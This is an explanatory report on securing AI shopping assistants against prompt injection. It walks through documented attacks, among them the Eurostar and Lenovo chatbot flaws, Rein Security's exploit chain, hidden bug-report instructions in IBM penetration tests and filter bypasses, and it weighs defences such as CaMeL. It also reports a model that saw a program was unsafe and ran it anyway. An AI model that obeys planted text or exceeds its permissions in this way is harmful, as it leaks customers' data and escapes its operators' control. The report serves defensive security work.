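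A server can also mislabel text without any forgery. Seven of the 17 plugins gave the model website text, which can include customer reviews, as if the operator had written it. In a sample of 100 online shops, 13 chatbots repeated details from reviews when asked about them. In tests with loose instructions, a planted comment took control of the chatbot's search tool in 41% of runs when the software appended the comment to the operator's instructions, and in 13% when it labelled the comment as a tool result. The assistant can still read and summarise reviews when they are labelled correctly.

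### Eurostar's check of only the latest message

Eurostar's website has a chatbot that answers questions about train travel. *Eurostar AI vulnerability* (Donald, 2025) describes how the security company Pen Test Partners tested it. The server ran each new message through a filter and signed the ones that passed. The browser sent back the whole conversation each time, but the server checked only the latest message. Donald could therefore alter an earlier message and end with a harmless one, and the altered message went to the model unchecked. This revealed the chatbot's instructions and the name of the model behind it.

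Donald did not consider the flaws very serious, because the chatbot could do very little. The testing followed Eurostar's rules for security researchers and did not include attempts to open other customers' conversations. *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, a critical reply, argues that the findings showed neither unauthorised access nor concrete harm. That is a fair judgement of this chatbot, but the same flaw in an assistant that can change orders would let a customer bypass the filter and then try to misuse the tools.

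City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Eurostar has fixed the flaws, but Donald was less sure that it had fixed them all. Eurostar did not answer the first report of the flaws, in June 2025, and later said it had no record of that report. The company had meanwhile replaced its reporting address with an online form.

Other developers have made the same mistake. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the widely used website system Drupal, describes two filters that skip the earlier messages in a conversation. Checking only the newest message is reasonable if the server keeps the history, because the server checked the earlier messages when they arrived, but it is unsafe when the browser supplies the history.

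A server could run the filter on the whole conversation each time, but this would make long chats slower and more expensive. Donald recommends a signature that covers the message, its conversation and the filter's decision. The server can check this signature quickly on every request, and a customer cannot move an approved message into another conversation.

### How the server knows which shopper is speaking

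When a shopper logs in, the server gives the app a token, which the app sends with later requests. The server should use this token to find the account. If it instead relies on a customer number elsewhere in the request, the shopper could change that number and might see someone else's orders.

The model should not choose the account either. If it fills in the customer number for an order lookup tool, a shopper could claim to be someone else, or a hostile review could supply a number. If the orchestrator takes the number from the login instead, a misled model can still look up the wrong order, but only one that belongs to the same shopper. Shoppers then can't ask about a partner's parcel unless the retailer offers shared accounts.

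Conversations need the same protection. Eurostar's website gave each conversation a long random identifier, but the server also accepted invented ones such as "1" or "hello". The server should create the identifiers itself. Random identifiers are hard to guess but can still leak, for example through a log or a screenshot, so the server should also check that the conversation belongs to the shopper requesting it.

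A stolen token works until the server stops accepting it. In Gao and colleagues' second test, tokens from 30 apps still worked after 90 days. Many had no expiry date, and one was valid until 2125. Another was supposed to last an hour, but the server still accepted it 128 days after it expired. In most of these apps, a thief could mainly use the AI feature at the developer's expense. A shopping app's token may also give a thief access to the customer's orders and addresses.

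Short-lived tokens don't have to inconvenience shoppers, because the app can renew them in the background. The retailer can ask for the password again before a sensitive step, such as changing the default address. It can also let people ask general product questions without logging in, as long as it limits how many they can ask and gives the model no access to any account.

### How the app displays answers

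Web pages use a code called HTML for headings, links and pictures. HTML can also contain small programs, which the browser runs when it opens the page. If a chat window displays the model's answers as HTML without checking them, anyone who can influence an answer may be able to run a program on the reader's device. This attack, called cross-site scripting, is much older than language models.

Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, had this flaw. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) dates the case to 18 August 2025. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the news site's researchers used a single message to make Lena write an answer containing hidden code. When the browser displayed the answer, the code sent the user's session cookie to an outside server. A session cookie works like the token in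 an app, so whoever has it can often act as the logged-in user.

At that point the researchers had attacked only their own session. But Lenovo's server saved the answer, and a customer could ask to speak to a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the code ran again and sent out the agent's cookie. An attacker could have used the cookie to enter the support system as that agent and possibly read other customers' chats. Lenovo fixed the flaw and said the researchers' report had allowed it to do so without putting customers at risk.

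Eurostar's chat window also ran code from the model's answers. Donald demonstrated this only in the tester's own browser.

In both tests, the user's own message caused the harmful answer. A shopping assistant also reads reviews, so a stranger's review could in principle cause a harmful answer in a shopper's chat, but neither test covered this.

The safest fix is to display the model's answer as plain text. The app can still show product cards if the model supplies only a product number and ordinary software adds the name, picture, price and link from the catalogue. A filter can allow a few harmless kinds of formatting, such as bold type and lists, and remove everything else. The assistant then can't create a new layout for an unusual comparison, but few shoppers are likely to miss that ability.

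Even when the app blocks programs, a picture's address can leak private details, just as the assistant's own web requests can. A phone usually fetches a picture as soon as an answer appears, so the app should load pictures only from servers the retailer has approved. The screens that support agents use need the same protections, since agents open conversations that strangers have written.

### What certificate pinning and app attestation achieve

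Retailers can also make the app harder to study or imitate by protecting its connection with certificate pinning. A phone normally accepts a server's certificate, its digital proof of identity, if any of a long list of organisations has vouched for it. The phone's owner can add to that list, which is how Gao and colleagues decrypted the traffic of the apps they tested. An app with pinning accepts only certificates that match the retailer's own.

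Pinning protects shoppers if someone tricks them into trusting a false certificate. It also slows down a device owner who wants to read the traffic, but a determined owner can alter the app to remove the check. If the retailer changes its certificate without preparing the app, customers may be unable to connect until they update. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison that found only a small fraction of apps implemented pinning correctly.

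Gao and colleagues measured defences against interception but did not report separate results for pinning. Of the 444 apps, 143 had at least one defence, and the researchers got past the defences in 58 of those. The most common defence was to ignore the phone's setting for routing traffic through another computer. It failed in 48 of the 59 apps that used it alone, while combinations of defences failed in only 3 of 43. These defences hide a weak backend but don't fix it, so anyone who learns its address another way can still use it.

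App attestation, which Apple and Google both offer, helps the server recognise the retailer's genuine app. The server sends a one-time challenge, and the phone returns a signed statement that the request comes from an unmodified copy of the app. The server has to verify the statement itself, because a modified app could falsely report that the check had passed. Attestation could have made the 92 open backends harder to abuse with a simple program, but it doesn't replace a login, because it identifies the app and not the customer.

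App attestation can't show whether a message is safe. A shopper can type a prompt injection into the genuine app, and a product review containing one reaches the model through the retailer's backend without passing through a phone. If the retailer also offers the assistant on its website, an attacker can use it there to avoid app attestation. A strict attestation policy also shuts out some honest customers, such as those with older or modified phones. A retailer could therefore let unverified devices search the catalogue but require an extra login step before they change an order.

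## Message filters and monitoring, and a flaw disclosed in 2026

A message can be hostile even when it comes from the genuine app and a logged-in customer, so a retailer can add a message filter, which checks text going into and out of the language model. In July 2026 the security company Rein Security published a description of a flaw in a large retailer's shopping assistant and argued that such filters leave too much unmonitored. The argument is largely right, but the flaw supports it less than Rein suggests.

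### What a message filter can see

A filter can be a list of forbidden phrases, a small classifier or a second language model. Companies often sell filters as part of a product called a gateway. The filter checks incoming messages for attempts to override the retailer's instructions and for requests unrelated to shopping. Flippi's intent classifier also separates out these unrelated requests. The filter then checks the assistant's replies for material such as offensive language, card numbers or passages from the retailer's instructions.

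Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to compare two blenders. The orchestrator searches the catalogue and fetches a web page about them. A hidden instruction on the page causes the model to call one tool to get the shopper's address and another to fetch a second web page, with the address included in the request. The model then tells the shopper that the cheaper blender is easier to clean. A filter that checks only the shopper's question and the final answer would miss this leak, because it happened in the tool calls between them. Such a filter would probably have missed the leak in F-Secure's test too.

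How much a filter misses depends on where the retailer installs it. The model receives tool results and sends tool requests as text, so a filter around every model call could inspect both. It would have to check whole web pages as well as short questions, often several times for one answer. It still could not inspect what a tool did after receiving a request. If the retailer rents a service that both fetches pages and runs the model, the retailer's own filter may never receive the fetched text.

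Some harmful requests contain nothing for a filter to find. Tenable (2026), a security company, reported that a chatbot made by Yuma AI for online shops would give a customer's purchases and shipping address to anyone who entered an email address or an order number, without requiring a login. A question about an order reads the same whether the customer or a stranger types it, so only a login check can tell them apart.

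### Why most blocked messages can be honest

Suppose an assistant receives one million messages a day, 100 of which are hostile. The retailer's filter catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Hostile | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Under 1% of the blocked messages are real attacks. If employees spent 30 seconds reviewing each blocked message, they would need about 84 hours a day. The retailer would probably review a small sample and miss most of the attacks the filter had caught.

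Honest customers can easily sound like attackers. A shopper who writes "forget what I said before and show me red ones" is asking the assistant to disregard earlier instructions, which is also how many injections begin. The retailer could set the filter to block only 0.1% of honest messages, or about 1,000 a day, but the filter would then probably catch fewer attacks. If its catch rate fell to 80%, 20 hostile messages would get through each day instead of five.

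An attacker can also try again with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one message through after 14 attempts, and about a 90% chance after 45. The retailer can slow down accounts that trigger many blocks, but it can't treat a single block as proof of an attack, because at a 1% error rate, a customer who sends 100 honest messages should expect one to be blocked.

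The example counts only messages that customers type, so it leaves out hostile reviews, which a filter at the chat box never checks.

### The flaw Rein Security disclosed

Rein's researchers found the flaw on 12 March 2026 and told the retailer the next day, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. They published their findings on 16 July, after a 90-day waiting period, and said the retailer had still not fixed the flaw. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

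The assistant helps shoppers find and compare products and answers their questions. The researchers ran the retailer's Android app on a simulated phone and decrypted its traffic, as any phone owner can. They had no special access to the retailer's systems. They saw that the app sent its requests to the retailer's backend, which passed them to a large cloud provider's AI search service for retrieval-augmented generation.

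The researchers began with the comparison feature, which read pages from other websites and listed them under "Sources". They got it to retrieve a page they controlled, which let them add their own text to the model's input.

They then noticed that the app's main chat appeared to use an intent classifier to reject messages that were not about shopping, while the ordinary search field had weaker checks. Rein says instructions typed into the search field could get around the classifier.

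The assistant also disclosed some of its internal instructions and details of its tools. The researchers say they then constructed an input that made the agent's backend environment run code. They also found Google Maps keys in the app's decrypted traffic.

Rein saw the assistant only from outside, so the design choices in this table are inferences from how it behaved.

| What the researchers found | Likely design choice behind it | A safer choice | What the safer choice costs |
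|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison feature fetched their page | No effective limit on which sites it reads | Read only selected sites | Fewer sources on unusual products |
| The search field had weaker checks than the chat | Separate checks for each text field | One check just before the model | Slower searches and more mistaken blocks |
| Instructions and tool details leaked | Reliance on the model to keep them secret | Assume that customers can read them | Developers must keep secrets elsewhere |
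| Code ran in the backend | A path from the model's input to software that runs code | No such path, or an isolated machine | Fewer calculations, or more engineering |
| The traffic contained map keys | Keys sent to the phone | Keys that work only for maps, or stay on the server | Extra upkeep or server work |

The leaked tool details did little harm by themselves, but an attacker could use them to choose what to target. A retailer can't withhold them from the model, which needs the definitions to use the tools. Running code was much more serious, because without it the researchers would have had only a misleading comparison and some internal text.

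The map keys don't depend on the other four findings, though Rein describes all five as a chain. Anyone who decrypted the app's traffic could have found the keys without messaging the assistant. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't report whether they worked for anything besides maps. Some older Google keys did once their owners enabled Gemini.

### What the disclosure leaves open

Rein has a commercial interest in its conclusion. According to SecurityWeek's *Rein Security Emerges From Stealth With $8M, Bringing Inside-Out AppSec Approach*, the company started in 2024 and sells technology that protects applications from the inside while they run. Help Net Security's *Rein Security launches to provide protection inside application production environments* lists AI agents among what the product covers. Rein advises retailers to look beyond traffic and watch what their agents do as they run, which is close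 to what it sells. This doesn't make the findings false, but as long as the retailer is unnamed, outsiders can't ask for its version or check whether it has since fixed the flaw.

The biggest open question is where the code ran. Some AI services give the model a temporary, isolated machine for calculations, where an attacker might gain very little. SecurityInfoWatch reported that the code ran in the agent's backend environment, which could mean an isolated machine like this or one connected to customer records.

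Rein says its researchers changed no production systems and accessed no user data beyond their own test session. This was responsible, but it means they did not demonstrate access to other customers' data. The account also does not describe them placing or changing an order.

Rein argues that gateways cannot observe tool calls, page fetches or the sequence of actions, and that attackers can also manipulate the models inside the gateways. The first point holds for any filter that checks only the question and the answer. The case doesn't test the second point very well, because the researchers got in mainly through a search field with weaker checks. It is largely unclear how the chat's stronger filter would have handled the same input.

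Better monitoring might not have led to a quicker repair either. The retailer had a report of the flaw within a day of its discovery and, by Rein's account, had not fixed it four months later.

### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agents in 2025. Neither agent was a shopping assistant, but the testers could follow their attacks further than Rein did, and their account covers what an attacker gains by running code.

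The first agent helped programmers fix bugs. Anyone who could view a project could describe a problem in it, and a project owner then tagged the description to start the agent. The agent read the description, looked through a copy of the project's code and suggested a repair. It could run commands from an approved list that excluded those its developers considered dangerous.

The testers hid instructions in a bug description. The website displayed them as blank space, so the owner saw a harmless report, but the agent read the raw text. Some approved commands had little-known features that could start other commands, which let the testers run code of their choice. From there they reached storage that held copies of other subscribers' projects.

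The second product let customers build their own agents and included a tool for running code, on the assumption that customers would add safeguards before release. When the testers asked for a program that would give them control of the machine, the model recognised that the program might be unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let the testers run code without involving the model, and a filter or a better-trained model would not have prevented that.

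The machine behind the second product could contact any outside server. It contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept files from one session to the next, so one customer might have found another's data.

In both tests and in Rein's account, code ended up running where the developers had not meant to let outsiders run it. The IBM team had the first agent's source code and a diagram of its servers, and they tested a separate copy so they could explore without endangering real users. Rein had only the public app. Eykholt and colleagues think a determined outsider could have learned much the same about the bug-fixing agent, but more slowly.

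In interviews, the first team said it had considered its users protected because anyone who tagged a bug report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the hidden text made that consent meaningless. The developers had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which had worked for ordinary software. It raised no alarm during the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an unfamiliar internet address.

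The two tests make Rein's report more believable, because a different team found the same kind of weakness in products that had gone through stricter development and review than most open-source agents. Two tests are too few to show how common such flaws are.

### Applying the same filter to every entry point

The easiest way to fix the gap in the search field is to check text just before it enters the model, whichever part of the app it came from. Developers then don't have to remember to protect each text field, and any field they add later gets the same check. The check covers typed and spoken messages and words in uploaded photos. It also covers the follow-up questions that the app suggests, because a customer can alter the request sent by tapping one.

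A shared filter disrupts the search bar most, because customers expect search results almost at once and search far more often than they chat. At ten million searches a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% would interrupt about 100,000. The retailer can avoid most of this by sending the model only the searches that need an answer in sentences. Someone who types "phone charger" can get ordinary keyword results, which don't need a filter because no model is involved.

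The retailer can run the same filter on reviews and fetched pages, but these texts are harder to judge than a shopper's question. Nimase and colleagues used a second model to screen listings, and it missed most of the persuasive rewrites.

Filters are still useful because they stop crude attacks at little cost per message and keep people from using the assistant as a free general chatbot. But a retailer that lets the model call a dangerous tool whenever the filter approves a message is relying on a guarantee the filter can't provide.

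### Training the model to resist

JD.com included hostile messages in its model's training so that the model itself learns to refuse them. *SIA* (Zhai, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes how the company started with Qwen2.5-14B, a freely available Alibaba model, and taught it about products and safety together.

The security team first reviewed and edited 10,000 examples of risky questions with suitable answers. The engineers then trained a second model to attack the first model. It wrote 10,000 jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get a model to give answers its operator forbids, such as advice on disguising a banned product as a permitted one. The first model answered them, the security team corrected the answers, and the engineers used the corrected answers for further training.

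They tested the finished model on jailbreaks about eight kinds of forbidden content. The share of successful attacks fell on average from 16.68% to 13.65%, though results varied by subject. Attacks on an otherwise identical model without the safety training succeeded 16.20% of the time, so most of the improvement came from that training.

| Type of content | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
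| Politically sensitive | 34.16% | 28.60% |
| Religious | 19.59% | 11.11% |
| Prohibited goods | 10.85% | 7.81% |
| Infringement of rights | 13.94% | 14.08% |
| Average of all eight | 16.68% | 13.65% |

About one attack in seven still worked. That is a modest gain for 20,000 examples that people had to check, but the examples didn't make the model worse at its job. The rest of the training raised its accuracy on product attributes from 50.65% to 91.72%, and its general abilities stayed about the same. The tests did not measure how often it refused honest questions, which is where a more cautious model would be expected to become less useful.

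The results provide little evidence about prompt injection through reviews, because the test messages were all attempts to obtain forbidden content, not to make an assistant misuse a tool. A model could refuse every question about banned goods and still follow a planted instruction to change an address, because changing an address is legal.

JD.com also uses the model to help judge risks, where the improvement was much larger. The model scored 91.43 for detecting phishing emails, compared with 59.46 for a version of the original model that the company had trained more conventionally. Recognising an attack on someone else may be easier to teach than resisting one, but the two sets of tests are too different to tell.

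A retailer needs control over a model's training to copy this approach, but many retailers rent their models from another company. Even JD.com would have to repeat much of the work whenever it moved to a newer model. A newer model may also resist attacks better without special training, so a retailer should test one before paying for 20,000 examples.

### Recording and checking tool calls

The orchestrator runs every tool, so it can record each call regardless of the model's later reply to the shopper. A useful record contains the time, the account, the tool's name, the values the model supplied and the outside text it had already read. In the blender example, the record would show an address lookup during a product comparison, followed by a request to an unfamiliar website. An investigator could then find the page that caused these calls and look for other shoppers whose assistants had read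 it.

Eykholt and colleagues found that the logs did not always include the agents' internal steps. Ordinary logs recorded what the agents did to the surrounding systems, but developers seldom used them to stop an action in progress, because checking first would slow the agent down. Reading the logs the next day can help the retailer remove a hostile review, but by then it is too late to stop a leak.

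The orchestrator can also check each call against simple rules before running it. This is easy under fixed routing, because any call outside the chosen route is an error. It is harder in a tool loop, because some legitimate requests take far more calls than others, as the Shopee test showed. An unusually long series of calls would therefore be a poor sign of an attack.

Rules work better when they apply to rare actions, because most honest shoppers never take those actions. As a second invented example, suppose that in a million conversations, 2,000 honest shoppers change a delivery address and hostile text makes the assistant change 20 more. The retailer holds any change made shortly after the model has read a review or web page. If this rule stops all 20 hostile changes and 5% of the honest ones, it holds 120 changes, and one in six is hostile. In the first example, fewer than one in 100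 of the message filter's blocks were correct.

Employees could check 120 cases in an hour or two, but the 100 honest shoppers would have to wait, and some of their parcels would leave the warehouse before anyone checked their cases.

A complete log of tool calls also creates a privacy risk, because it holds the orders, addresses and questions that the retailer is trying to protect, often in a system that more of its employees can open. The retailer can reduce this risk by recording only the kinds of detail a tool returned, such as "address", and not the address itself. An investigator would then know that an address had leaked but might have to look up whose it was.

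### How well retailers can see what their agents do

The 2026 evidence suggests that many retailers connect agents to their data faster than they learn to monitor those agents. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and most of it concerns AI that employees use rather than assistants for shoppers.

Netskope, one of those companies, analysed 15 months of data from some of its retail customers. *Retail AI leaks sensitive data to unauthorised users* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 9.5% of these customers' AI security alerts involved a system showing protected information to someone without permission to see it. The number of agents connecting to outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI systems tools and data, rose by about 400%.

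The 9.5% is a share of alerts, not of AI answers, and it covers only organisations that could detect this kind of leak. Retail looks typical. Across all industries, IT Brief UK puts the figure at 924 in every 10,000 alerts, or 9.2%, compared with 8,752 in which people sent the AI data they should not have sent.

Netskope's *Beyond Shadow AI* (2026) nevertheless calls information coming out of AI systems "the primary architectural risk". IT Brief UK reports that such leaks rose from 12 to 31 a week at the average organisation within a year, which gives the claim some support. But companies also connected many more agents to their data, so the rise doesn't show that each connection became less safe.

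Retailers have made more progress in managing their own employees' AI use. In Netskope's retail data, the share of employees who used company-managed AI accounts rose from 40% to 73%. Geller (2026), in *Retailers tamp down shadow AI but struggle to oversee agentic sprawl*, also reports tighter control of employees' tools but describes visibility into agents as a major challenge. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls for one request is harder to track than an employee account, even when the company knows the agent exists.

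Monitoring also depends on knowing where the sensitive data is. A retailer can't write a rule about tools that return home addresses if it doesn't know which tools return them. In a 2026 report on retail and e-commerce by the security company Thales, only 37% of organisations knew where all of their data was stored, and 41% could classify all of it. Buying another product may not help much, since 76% already ran at least five data protection tools and only 39% were highly confident that they understood what those tools did.

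### Testing before release

A retailer can look for these flaws itself before customers use the assistant. Testing is safest on a separate copy of the whole system with invented customers, where testers can let an attack finish. Giving them the source code saves time. They should try every text field and every source of outside text, and check the assistant's tool calls as well as its replies to judge the result.

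Testers need to run each attack many times, because a model can react differently to the same text. F-Secure's hostile review worked in 12 of 100 runs. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a test of 100 runs has about a 37% chance of missing it. Testers need roughly 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The attacks also have to change during the test, because researchers generally get many more past a filter when they keep adapting them to it than when they use a fixed list of test messages. Attackers can do the same with a public assistant, especially one that explains its refusals. The bug-fixing agent in the IBM test gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could have practised on their own project before attacking a more valuable one.

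Any new model, tool or set of instructions can invalidate an earlier test result. For an assistant with three entry points and four models behind a router, running 50 attacks 300 times each on every combination would take 180,000 conversations. At a hypothetical ten cents per conversation, each round of testing would cost $18,000, plus the wages of the people who write the attacks and read the results. A large retailer can easily pay this before a major release, but probably not before each small change to the instructions. It could reserve the 300 runs for attacks that might reach an address, a payment or a code tool, and run attacks that can only produce a bad recommendation far fewer times.

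## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Filters, safety training and monitoring all let some attacks through. A retailer can still limit the damage by having ordinary software restrict what the assistant can access, change and spend. These restrictions apply even when the model is following an attacker's instructions.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, advises developers in its August 2026 list to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP also moved a risk called excessive agency from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP thinks few incidents become public because teams work hard to prevent them.

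OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition covers both an assistant that cancels the wrong order by mistake and one misled by a hostile review. Such an assistant may have tools it doesn't need, tools that reach too much data, or the ability to take serious actions without an independent check.

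### Looking up an order without exposing another customer's

The login, not the model, should determine whose account the assistant can see. The table compares an unsafe design for an order lookup tool with a safer one.

| | Unsafe lookup | Safer lookup |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | A customer number and an order number | An order number |
| How the server identifies the customer | By the number from the model | By the login session |
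| What the server checks | That the order exists | That the order belongs to the logged-in customer |
| What the model gets back | The full order, with the address | The parcel's status and delivery date |

Ana is logged in, and either she or a hostile review gets the model to look up one of Ben's orders. With the unsafe lookup, the model supplies Ben's customer number, the server finds the order, and Ben's address enters Ana's conversation. With the safer lookup, the server checks whether the order is Ana's and, because it isn't, returns the same "not found" answer as for an order that doesn't exist.

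The unsafe lookup can leak Ben's order only because the tool uses a database account that can read everyone's orders. OWASP gives this kind of shared account as an example of excessive permissions.

Even with the customer number removed from the tool, the server has to check on every call, including returns and cancellations, that the order belongs to the customer making the request. Otherwise, a customer might get a furniture shop's chatbot to return someone else's sofa by giving it that order's number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes this risk.

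### Narrower tools and spending limits

The safer lookup can still expose Ana's own orders, so the retailer also has to limit what a misled assistant can do within one account. A general order-editing tool might let it change the items, the payment method and the address. A narrow tool could offer only three delivery instructions: leave the parcel at the door, with a neighbour or in a locker. A misled assistant could still choose the wrong instruction, but it couldn't redirect the parcel to another street. Shoppers would have to use the order page to enter anything else, such as a gate code.

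The database can enforce similar limits. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant that recommends products gets permission to read the product table and nothing else. Even if hostile text made the model request customer records, the database would reject the query. Retailers should also disconnect tools that developers tried and abandoned, because a misled model can still call them.

Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a guide for Android developers, warns that a misled model could run resource-intensive database queries in a loop and slow down the backend. A limit on the number of calls prevents this, but if it is too low, the assistant will also fail at long, legitimate searches. OWASP says such limits reduce the damage from excessive agency and give the retailer more time to notice it, though they don't prevent excessive agency itself.

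A spending limit has to cover more than one account. Suppose a shop lets assistants spend at most $50 a week without the shopper's approval, and a planted product review makes 10,000 assistants each order a $20 gadget. Every account stays under its limit, but shoppers pay $200,000 in total. If assistants normally order 40 of these gadgets a day, the server could pause automatic orders once they reached 400 in a day, which would limit the day's loss to $8,000. This rule would sometimes pause automatic orders of a product that had become popular for good reasons, and shoppers would have to use the normal checkout until an employee had looked into it.

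### Restricting web pages and code

Limiting the assistant to a fixed list of approved sites keeps out many hostile pages. The list also makes it harder for a misled model to send private details to an attacker's server, but only if the app's server checks redirects against the list too, since an approved site may forward a request to an unapproved one.

The retailer can go further and not let the model write web addresses at all. The search tool returns numbered results, the model selects one by number, and the server fetches exactly that page. The model then can't leak a customer's details by putting them in an address. Its search queries could still contain them, but those go to the search provider rather than to a server the attacker chose.

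An approved connection can still carry stolen data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a hostile instruction that makes an agent with permission to send email include sensitive information in a normal-looking message. The assistant's web tool should therefore only read pages, and never fill in forms or post comments, even on approved sites.

The assistant should run any code on an isolated machine that has no internet connection, no passwords and no files from other sessions. The second product in IBM's penetration tests failed all three conditions. *Design Patterns* says isolation did not make its example data-analysis agent less useful, but warns that code can still leak whatever data the agent gives it. Code that compares detergents by price per wash needs only prices and pack sizes, so the orchestrator should not give it customer data.

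### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Permissions don't stop a misled assistant from misusing the tools it is allowed to use. *Design Patterns* proposes a general rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The paper argues that an agent built to do anything is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. It proposes six designs that are more restrictive, shown here with what each would mean for a shop.

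| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | In the customer's message, cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any results | Change the data that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about that document |
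| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the program touches any outside text | Falsify data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The orchestrator deletes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Distort the search made from that message |

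Suppose a shopper asks for an email with today's delivery times. Under "plan, then execute", the model commits to looking up the deliveries and then sending one email to the shopper. A product name containing malicious instructions could change the text of the email, but it could not add a second recipient or cancel an order.

In the paper's customer service case, a furniture retailer's chatbot answers questions, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. It reads only the company's documents, so the main danger is the customer's message. The customer may want to embarrass the company with a screenshot, or may have pasted text without realising it was hostile. That text could make the chatbot look up the customer's data and put it in a link to an outside site.

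A classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture is easy to get around by adding a question about a sofa. A stricter system compares each message with a list of safe requests and runs a listed request only if the message is similar enough to it. A hostile message can then trigger only a request on the list, but the chatbot also refuses reasonable requests that its developers did not foresee.

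If the retailer wants the model to word the answer, the orchestrator can first delete the customer's message and keep only a cleaned-up request and its result. This removes any instruction in the message to build a link, but it also makes the answer less personal. For example, a customer who explains that the sofa has to arrive before a family visit might get only a delivery date.

### Summarising reviews one at a time

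The product recommender in *Design Patterns* summarises reviews, so a malicious review of one toaster could make the recommender criticise another. The recommender could quote a review for each claim, but shoppers would have to check the quotes and still wouldn't learn why it had left a toaster out.

With map-reduce, a separate model call handles each review and can only fill in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then counts the answers and ranks the toasters. A hostile review can contain false claims about its own toaster, as any fake review can, but it can't affect how the model reads the other reviews.

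For example, if 150 of a toaster's 200 reviews call it easy to use, the score is 75%. One fake review raises it to 75.1%. An attacker would need 300 fake reviews to reach 90%, and a shop is much more likely to notice 300 fakes than one. The protection is weaker for new products, because if a product has only three reviews, one fake counts for a third of the score.

Shoppers lose details that don't fit the categories. A reviewer may mention that a toaster is too short for sourdough slices, but the summary will leave this out unless someone thought to include a category for slice length. The paper suggests having a model propose categories for each product. The app could also show shoppers a few original reviews below the scores, without passing them to the planning model.

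Reading each review separately takes many model calls, but the retailer can do this once per review, when it arrives, and store the answers. The reviews would then need rereading only if a shopper asked an unexpected question.

### CaMeL and what it costs in completed tasks

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-model design with a program written in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools.

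The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these labels against the developer's rules. Suppose a shopper asks the assistant to find a water filter and email the details to a friend. A rule can allow the email if the shopper typed the friend's address but block it if the address came from a web page, even though emailing someone was part of the plan. The same rule would also block a legitimate request to send a school supply list to the teacher named on the school's website.

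Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks such as paying a bill, some with planted instructions. In two 2026 comparisons, it stopped every attack but made the agents much less useful. In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o mini completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 30.0% with CaMeL, while the success rate of attacks fell from 30.7% to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

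Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems, and GPT-4o mini is an old model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models and found that the loss in completed tasks tended to shrink as the models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. A retailer with a current model can therefore expect to lose less than half of its completed tasks, at least when the assistant can plan the task in advance.

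Many shopping tasks can't be fully planned in advance, because the next step depends on what the assistant finds. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require one, 20 of them about shopping. The shopping tasks take 9.3 steps on average, and the agent has 39 tools. Agents protected by CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

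The new tasks also include outside instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. A retailer's own assistant needs fewer such instructions because its tools connect directly to the backend, but it still has to change its plan when a product is out of stock. Developers can write this case into the plan beforehand, for instance by having the assistant offer the shopper a replacement and wait for an answer.

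CaMeLoT, one of two extensions of CaMeL that appeared in autumn 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a retailer could require a confirmation before every order. The software would then look for any path through the plan that skips the confirmation and send it back to the privileged model to fix. Nikolaou and colleagues note that checking first avoids wasted tool calls and having to undo half-finished work, but may reject some safe plans.

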